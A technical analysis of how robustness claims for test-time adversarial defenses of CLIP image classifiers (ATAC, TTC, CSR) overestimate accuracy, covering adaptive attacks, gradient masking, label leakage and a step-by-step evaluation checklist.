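| CIFAR-100 | 86.27% | 11.25% | 5.83% | 9.06% | 1.67% | 0.83% |
| Caltech256 | 90.86% | 47.50% | 15.83% | 27.25% | 8.75% | 4.58% |
| OxfordPets | 87.46% | 45.83% | 10.83% | 24.64% | 1.67% | 0.00% |
| StanfordCars | 70.80% | 18.33% | 4.17% | 12.84% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
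| EuroSAT | 66.57% | 9.17% | 6.25% | 13.57% | 1.67% | 0.83% |
| DTD | 76.06% | 15.42% | 3.33% | 11.40% | 0.83% | 0.42% |
| Average, as published | 76.67% | 24.25% | 7.21% | 16.46% | 2.78% | 1.28% |
| Average, recalculated | 79.67% | 24.58% | 7.71% | 16.46% | 2.43% | 1.11% |

Most of the published averages don't match the rows above them, but the differences are too small to matter here. Sampling error is small too. If each dataset contributed 240 images, as the figures suggest, the standard error of ATAC's average is about 1.1 points under avoid and 0.7 under lure.

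Su and Balogh also list different counterattack budgets for TTC, 2/255 in the adaptive tests and 4/255 in the PGD baseline. Part of TTC's drop may therefore come from running a weaker version of the defense. TTC also started with much lower accuracy, which limited how far it could drop.

### Why avoiding the gate did worse

Avoid left ATAC with more than three times the accuracy that lure did, which surprised Su and Balogh. Avoid seems like it should be the easier attack, since PGD at 1/255 already leaves undefended CLIP with about 3% accuracy, and an attacker with a budget of 4/255 has plenty left for controlling the score. Su and Balogh explain that the two parts of the avoid loss conflict, because the more an untargeted attack raises CLIP's loss, the more consistently the copies shift back.

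This explains why the attack struggled and suggests how to improve it. At CLIP's usual temperature, pushing a misclassified image another 0.01 in cosine similarity towards the wrong class raises cross-entropy by about 1. Lowering the gate's score from 1 to just below 0.85 adds only 0.15 to the attack's objective when $\lambda = 1$. The attack can therefore raise its objective more by making CLIP's mistake more confident than by switching off the correction, even though a slight mistake is all it needs. Su and Balogh report no other values of $\lambda$.

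A better avoid loss would reward damage to CLIP only up to a point and penalise the score only while it is above the threshold:

$$\min(M, \kappa) - \lambda \max(0,\; s - 0.85).$$

$M$ is the margin loss, which is positive when CLIP errs, and $\kappa$ is a small positive target. Once CLIP is wrong by $\kappa$, the rest of the attack focuses on lowering the score. Targeting a particular wrong class may also help, since it changes the direction of the shift that ATAC estimates. Until someone tries such attacks, the 24.25% figure is weak evidence of how hard ATAC's gate is to evade.

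One advantage of Lure is that the correction itself can cause the error. Su and Balogh suggest that Lure also finds perturbations that still work after the flip and rotations. The formula for the corrected margin is consistent with both explanations, because lowering the copies' margin has seven times the effect that raising the loss on the copies' average alone would suggest. The adaptive attack on DBD by Liu, Chen and colleagues also succeeded even though most of its images still triggered the gate.

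### How much of ATAC's accuracy is real

Su and Balogh describe what remains after these attacks as "nontrivial robustness". In their tables, CLIP models fine-tuned on adversarial images are about as robust. On the same six datasets and at the same budget, TeCoA averages 6.8% and a related method, PMG-AFT, 7.6% under ten steps of PGD. These attacks are also white-box, since they target the fine-tuned models directly. ATAC has much higher clean accuracy on these datasets, at 57% compared with 33% and 34% for the fine-tuned models. If its 7.7% robust accuracy held up, ATAC would offer the better trade-off.

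ATAC's reported robust accuracy would probably fall under a stronger attack. Ten steps from one random start give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the bound is probably looser for ATAC than for a static model because the attacker has to pass gradients through six encodings, a soft gate and a correction that magnifies small differences between the encodings. The published results also list the avoid and lure attacks separately. Counting an image as robust only if both attacks fail could lower the figure but not raise it, and would require no additional attack runs.

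An evaluator could add a third attack that fools both branches at once:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \min\big\{ M(u(x')),\; M(c(x')) \big\}.$$

If both margin losses are positive, the gate's decision no longer matters and the attacker doesn't need its gradient. This approach suits TTC particularly well, because the noise can put the same image on either side of the threshold in different runs. It is harder to use against ATAC, because the image must fool CLIP and the copies' average margin must be below six sevenths of the image's own negative margin, so most of the perturbation's effect must remain after the transformations.

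Recording which branch each image takes makes these results easier to interpret. If an avoid attack fails mostly on images that triggered the gate, it needs more weight on the score. If it fails on images that did not trigger the gate, its attack on plain CLIP is too weak, which is easy to fix.

### The attack that TTC's authors wrote down

Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can defeat test-time defenses, and they write one down for TTC. It replaces the whole counterattack with a single step from random noise $\delta^0$ and maximises the classification loss of the result:

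$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L\Big(v\big(x' + \delta^0 + \eta\,\nabla_{\delta^0} \|v(x'+\delta^0) - v(x')\|\big),\; y\Big).$$

They say PGD on this objective may break the defense but report no results. The formula also leaves out the gate, so it attacks only the branch on which TTC intervenes. A perturbation that works on that branch could raise the drift above 0.2. TTC would then classify the image with plain noise added, and the attack might no longer work.

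The lure attack by Su and Balogh is the closest published test. It uses the same single step and adds the soft gate and the drift term. But it takes the sign of the inner gradient, which passes no useful derivative, so it effectively treats the direction of the counterattack as fixed. The formula by Xing and colleagues keeps the raw gradient and therefore needs second derivatives. The lure attack brought TTC down to about 1% without them, so they can't have mattered much.

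### Attacking the assumed difference

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (ICML 2026) extends the criticism of gates beyond TTC and ATAC. It finds that the reported robustness of six recent test-time defenses for CLIP is "substantially overestimated" and that they fail under basic adaptive attacks. All six decide whether to keep or change the static model's prediction using a measurement they assume differs between clean and attacked images. The paper identifies this assumption as their fundamental weakness.

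The CLIP-MAD (Manipulating Assumed Difference) attack produces a wider range of adversarial images than the defenses were designed to handle. It doesn't need full gradients through the defense, and evaluators can combine it with existing attacks to strengthen them. In experiments on 13 datasets, it markedly reduced the robustness of a diverse set of defenses.

Avoiding full gradients saves a lot of computation. A gate makes this possible because the attacker only has to get the score onto the wrong side of a threshold, which a forward pass can check. A very simple attack could compute many perturbations on plain CLIP with different losses, target classes and numbers of steps, run the defended system on each, and keep any that it misclassifies. Changing only the attack on plain CLIP already considerably weakened MAC and CSR.

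The same weakness probably affects newer gates that separate clean images from attacked ones more clearly. Malik and colleagues found that TTC's pattern reverses under strong noise, where attacked images drift more than clean ones. Their gate adds noise of 24/255 and triggers when the drift exceeds 0.85. It did not trigger on about 90% of clean images. Replacing TTC's gate with it raised clean accuracy from 61.7% to 73.2% and left accuracy under attack almost unchanged.

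They show that the pattern persists across several attacks, including some that target only the image embedding. But these attacks all maximize damage to plain CLIP, and none is designed to keep the drift low. The pattern also largely disappears in adversarially trained CLIP models, so an image can fool a CLIP model without showing the pattern. For ordinary CLIP, an evaluator can test the gate by subtracting the average drift under strong noise from the attack's loss, as the avoid attack does with ATAC's score.

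## Signs that a reported CLIP robustness figure is too high

A paper's own tables can show that its robust accuracy is too high. ATAC, the CLIP defense by Su and Balogh, averaged 80.94% accuracy on attacked images but only 60.20% on clean ones. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always submit the clean image unchanged. At least 20 points of the 80.94% therefore come from a weak attack.

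### Masking and mismatch

An attack can fail on a defended model because of gradient masking, where the attack uses the defended model's gradients but they are misleading. It can also fail because of a mismatch, where the attack uses the gradients of a different model, usually plain CLIP, as in the main tests of TTC by Xing and colleagues.

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-attacked defenses with each fault. k-Winners-Take-All, whose loss jumps around between neighbouring inputs, is a case of masking. The original attack targeted the right model and left 67% accuracy. An attack that averaged gradients over 2,000 nearby points, ran for longer and kept the best image it found cut accuracy to 9%. A defense that compresses images as JPEGs is a case of mismatch. Its inventors had attacked the network without the compression, which left 74% accuracy. An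 attack that included the compression and aimed for confident mistakes cut accuracy to 1%.

Pintor and colleagues detect a mismatch between the attacked model and the defended one by counting the images that fool only the first. Under PGD, plain CLIP classifies 0.11% of images correctly and ATAC classifies 80.94%, so at least 80.8% of the images fool plain CLIP but not ATAC.

Evaluators can address gradient masking with a better loss, an approximate backward pass or averaging. If the figure is too high because the attack targeted plain CLIP, they need to attack the defended system instead. Extra attack steps on plain CLIP don't help and can even raise the defended model's accuracy, as they seem to do with ATAC.

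### The classic warning signs

Most of the signs below come from the checklist by Carlini and colleagues and from Pintor and colleagues.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious | Usual fault |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step does more damage than many | Many steps allow a finer search of the same region | Masking |
| Perturbations from another model do more damage than a direct attack | The direct attacker knows more | Masking |
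| Random noise or a query attack does more damage than a gradient attack | Gradients should make the search easier | Masking |
| The defended system's loss doesn't rise during the attack | Raising that loss is the purpose of the attack | Either |
| Accuracy rises with the budget | A larger budget includes all smaller perturbations | Either |
| Accuracy stays above chance at a huge budget | The attacker can erase the image | Either |
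| Accuracy is higher on attacked images than on clean ones | The clean image is within the budget | Mismatch |

The first three signs can appear only if someone has attacked the defended system directly. Many CLIP papers test only adversarial images computed against undefended CLIP, so the absence of these signs from their tables is not evidence that the robustness figure is accurate. The last three signs can appear without a direct attack.

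Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image, because averages can hide signs that a robustness figure is too high. Even if a direct attack breaks 60% of images and a transferred one breaks 50%, as expected, the transferred attack may have broken many images that the direct one missed. For the noise test, they suggest at least 10,000 random perturbations per image.

Pintor and colleagues automate checks for several of these signs. One check draws 100 random points very close to the image and raises a flag if the loss changes by more than 10% on average. Another flags an attack as unfinished if its last ten steps account for at least 1% of its total progress. This second check flagged the attack on every image for an ensemble defense whose inventors had used only ten PGD steps. With 100 steps, accuracy fell from 48% to 0%.

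The checks can also raise false alarms. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD without a perturbation budget on six published robust models, and for every model it failed on at least two of ten images. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. This seems too strong, because one of the six, the network by Carmon and colleagues, still had 57% to 60% accuracy in the later re-evaluations described above. An attack can get stuck far from the original image and still work well within a budget of 8/255.

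Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that a completely ineffective defense could pass it.

### ATAC's impossible accuracies

ATAC is more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones for all 13 datasets. The gap is largest on Country211, where the model has to name the country where a photograph was taken. ATAC classifies 16.45% of the clean images correctly and 65.55% of the attacked ones. Plain CLIP also gets only 15.25% of the clean images right, so the information about the correct country most likely came from the attacker.

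ATAC's accuracy also rises with the attack budget. Under PGD, it averages 59.99% at 1/255 and 80.94% at 4/255, and it rises on 12 of the 13 datasets. On StanfordCars, it goes from 27.12% to 70.80%. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack on six datasets, it rises from 55.25% at the smaller budget to 78.57% at the larger one.

A reader can correct part of the overestimate from the published accuracies alone. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 can also leave the image unchanged or use any perturbation of 1/255, so the lowest of the three published accuracies for each dataset is an upper bound on robust accuracy at 4/255. The average of these bounds over the 13 datasets is 54.6%, about 26 points below the headline figure.

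The most extreme figure is ATAC's 98.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 127.5/255, half of the pixel range. An attacker with this budget can turn every image the same mid-grey. ATAC always gives the same answer for the same image, and the ten classes are equally common, so it can classify at most 10% of the grey images correctly. The reported accuracy is therefore at least 88 points too high. On CIFAR-100, the same argument gives a limit of 1%, but ATAC scored 95.05%.

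Su and Balogh list ten steps of 1/255 as their default. If they kept that setting here, the gradient steps could move each pixel by only 10/255, and most of the budget would have gone to the random starting noise. The attack would then have been far too short for its budget, in addition to targeting the wrong model.

### The label hidden in the perturbation

Su and Balogh noticed the anomaly themselves and devote a section to it. They suggest that an untargeted attack relies too much on the correct label. The attack pushes the embedding away from the correct class, and a defense that estimates the direction of the push can reverse it.

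The gradient of CLIP's cross-entropy loss shows how this happens. With respect to the image embedding $v$, and ignoring the normalisation of $v$, it is

$$\nabla_v L = \frac{1}{T}\Big(\sum_i p_i t_i - t_y\Big),$$

where $t_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th class description and $t_y$ that of the correct one. Once CLIP confidently prefers a wrong class $j$, the gradient is close to $(t_j - t_y)/T$. The attack has already succeeded, but each further step still pushes the embedding away from $t_y$. The average shift of ATAC's transformed copies then points roughly back towards the correct description.

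The formula also explains how accuracy under attack can exceed CLIP's clean accuracy. Suppose CLIP mistakes a clean image of class $y$ for class $k$. An untargeted attack pushes the embedding along $t_k - t_y$, which adds information about the correct class that CLIP didn't have. An attack towards a chosen wrong class $g$ starts along $t_g - t_k$, which adds no information about $y$.

Su and Balogh tested their explanation with four variants of PGD on plain CLIP:

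- **A larger budget** of 127.5/255, meant to leak more of the label.
- **Early stopping**, which ends the attack as soon as CLIP makes a mistake.
- **A label-free attack**, which moves the embedding as far as possible from its original position.
- **A targeted attack**, which aims for a chosen wrong class.

| Attack on plain CLIP | CLIP, six datasets | ATAC, six datasets | ATAC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
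| Untargeted PGD, 4/255 | 0.03% | 81.36% | 91.80% |
| Untargeted PGD, 127.5/255 | 0.00% | 88.74% | 98.25% |
| Early-stopped | 0.03% | 54.13% | 59.70% |
| Label-free | 10.04% | 37.51% | 54.95% |
| Targeted | 0.21% | 35.44% | 53.50% |

The label-free attack is the weakest of the five on plain CLIP but the second strongest on ATAC. An evaluator who picks the attack that is strongest on plain CLIP may therefore pick one of the weakest against the defense.

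The results support the leakage explanation well. Su and Balogh say that the excess over clean accuracy "completely disappears" in the last three tests, but on DTD, a set of texture photographs, accuracy under the early-stopped attack was still 49.73%, compared with 38.46% on clean images. If the attack always takes at least one step before it checks whether the model is wrong, that step could leak some information about the label.

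They also take these results as a sign that ATAC doesn't depend entirely on the leak, because it still does at least as well as most competing defenses. But ATAC's figures here come from a targeted attack and the competitors' from untargeted PGD, so they aren't directly comparable. R-TPT, the best competitor, averages 32.6% on the same six datasets and beats ATAC on three of them. All of these attacks were also designed without accounting for the defense. On CIFAR-100, the targeted attack left ATAC with 18.02% accuracy, but the lure attack described in the previous section left it with only 5.83%.

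ATAC's result under AutoAttack is hardly more plausible than its result under PGD. Its accuracy under AutoAttack on these datasets was 59.31% at 1/255 and 60.23% at 4/255, close to the clean accuracy of 59.14%, which means that ATAC reversed almost every successful perturbation. Accuracy probably stayed near the clean level because AutoAttack returns the clean image where CLIP already errs, so the label can't leak there and ATAC mostly repeats CLIP's mistakes.

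### The same signs in CSR and TTC

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* reports similar anomalies for CSR. On its four fine-grained datasets, CSR averages 65.3% under ten-step PGD at 1/255 and 75.4% under 50-step PGD at 4/255, so a longer attack with four times the budget appears to do less damage. The latter is also slightly above the clean accuracy of 74.8%. The paper suggests that attacked images "implicitly encode directional priors" about the decision boundary and that CSR benefits from them, which describes the same leak in different terms.

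The paper also compares attack objectives on ImageNet, using 50 steps at 4/255. Clean accuracy was 40.9% for TTC and 62.5% for CSR.

| Objective | TTC, PGD | TTC, APGD | CSR, PGD | CSR, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the correct description | 2.7% | 0.3% | 60.3% | 60.1% |
| Towards a chosen wrong class | 25.4% | 6.2% | 46.9% | 45.0% |
| Away from the original embedding | 10.2% | 1.6% | 49.7% | 47.6% |

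TTC's accuracy ranges from 0.3% to 25.4% depending on the attack objective, at the same budget and number of steps. An evaluation with only targeted PGD could have reported a quarter of the images as robust. The objectives rank in the opposite order for CSR, where targeted attacks reduce accuracy the most, so an evaluator needs to test any new defense with all three.

The paper claims that CSR is consistently superior across these tests, but under targeted APGD the fine-tuned model FARE is slightly ahead, at 46.3%. FARE's accuracy stays between 45.9% and 46.7% under every attack in the comparison, at most 2.1 points below its 48.0% on clean images. This adds to the earlier doubt that the paper's attacks were aimed at the fine-tuned models.

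The names of attacks can also mislead. The paper labels its APGD results "AutoAttack" and explains in an appendix that they come from only the APGD part of the suite. The results therefore omit Square Attack, the part that might reveal masking.

### Rounding errors at CLIP's temperature

Even an attack on the right system can fail because of rounding. At CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, if the correct class leads a single rival by 0.2 in cosine similarity, the rival's probability is about $e^{-20}$, or $2 \times 10^{-9}$. The cross-entropy gradient depends on both this probability and $p_y - 1$, the small difference between the correct class's probability and 1.

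| Lead in cosine similarity | Rival's probability | In half precision | In single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0067 | Gradient survives | Gradient survives |
| 0.10 | 0.000045 | Correct-class term becomes zero | Gradient survives |
| 0.20 | 0.000000002 | Whole gradient becomes zero | Correct-class term becomes zero |

OpenAI's CLIP code uses half precision by default on a GPU, and running only the softmax in single precision may not stop the gradient from rounding to zero. At a lead of 0.2, dividing by the temperature raises the gradient to about $2 \times 10^{-7}$. Multiplying by a typical entry of a 512-number embedding, about 0.04, then reduces it to $9 \times 10^{-9}$, which half precision again rounds to zero.

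Defenses that exaggerate the differences between embeddings may produce such leads more often than plain CLIP does, much as the anti-adversary layer inflates confidence.

A margin loss on the cosine similarities avoids the problem. The whole attack should still run in single precision, because small gradients can also vanish inside the encoder. Pintor and colleagues show how much the choice of loss can matter against defensive distillation, an older defense that trains a network to saturate its softmax. The network's accuracy was 99% under APGD with cross-entropy and 0% under APGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR).

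An evaluator needs more than one loss because DLR also has weaknesses. Its denominator requires at least three classes, so it is undefined for PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images in CSR's benchmark. When a detector gave unusual inputs nearly equal class scores, accuracy was 20% under an attack using DLR and 2% under one using cross-entropy. Pintor and colleagues attribute the difference to DLR's tiny denominator.

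A temperature that is too high can also weaken an attack. Xing and colleagues' formula for CLIP's class probabilities has no temperature, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. If two classes' cosine similarities to the image differed by 0.2, their probabilities would then differ by a factor of only 1.22. With 1,000 classes, the cross-entropy attack would push the image embedding towards the average of the class descriptions instead of the closest wrong class. The paper's code may well include the usual temperature, but an evaluator should check.

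### A checking order for CLIP defenses

The checks below start with those that need almost no computation. Anyone who only wants to test a published claim can stop once accuracy falls clearly below the claimed figure.

1. **Read the tables.** Find out which model the attack targeted. Compare accuracy on attacked and clean images, then across budgets, and take the lowest figure for each dataset as the starting bound.

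2. **Check the numbers on about ten images.** Run everything in single precision, count gradients that are exactly zero, and measure how much the loss changes between nearby points and between repeated runs. Pintor and colleagues put this before any full attack, because running one on broken gradients wastes the computation.

3. **Try the grey image.** Submit a uniform mid-grey image to the defended system, several times if it is randomised. The share of test images whose label matches the answer is an upper bound at 127.5/255. An attack that leaves much higher accuracy at that budget isn't working.

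4. **Vary the attack on plain CLIP.** Compute untargeted, early-stopped, targeted and label-free perturbations, and run the defended system on all of them. Save the perturbed image even when an attack fails on CLIP. These attacks don't need gradients through the defense, and they already reduced ATAC's accuracy by more than half.

5. **Query the defended system.** Run Square Attack and RayS on it directly, and add random noise as a baseline.

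6. **Attack the whole defense.** Combine exact gradients, approximate backward passes and averaging as the defense requires, and attack both branches of any gate.

7. **Run the attack for longer.** Carlini, in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, suggests 1,000 steps as a safe starting point, since no realistic attacker could afford 10 or 100 steps but not 1,000. The published adaptive attacks on ATAC used ten. A convergence curve then shows whether 1,000 is enough.

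8. **Combine the results image by image.** Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of all attacks from the earlier steps, including the one that returns the clean image. Over $n$ test images, report

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{the defended system classifies } a(x) \text{ correctly}\big].$$

If the defense is randomised, the evaluator should test each final image on new random draws. If accuracy under the adaptive attack alone is much higher than this combined figure, the simpler attacks are succeeding on images where the adaptive attack fails, and the evaluator should go back to step 6.
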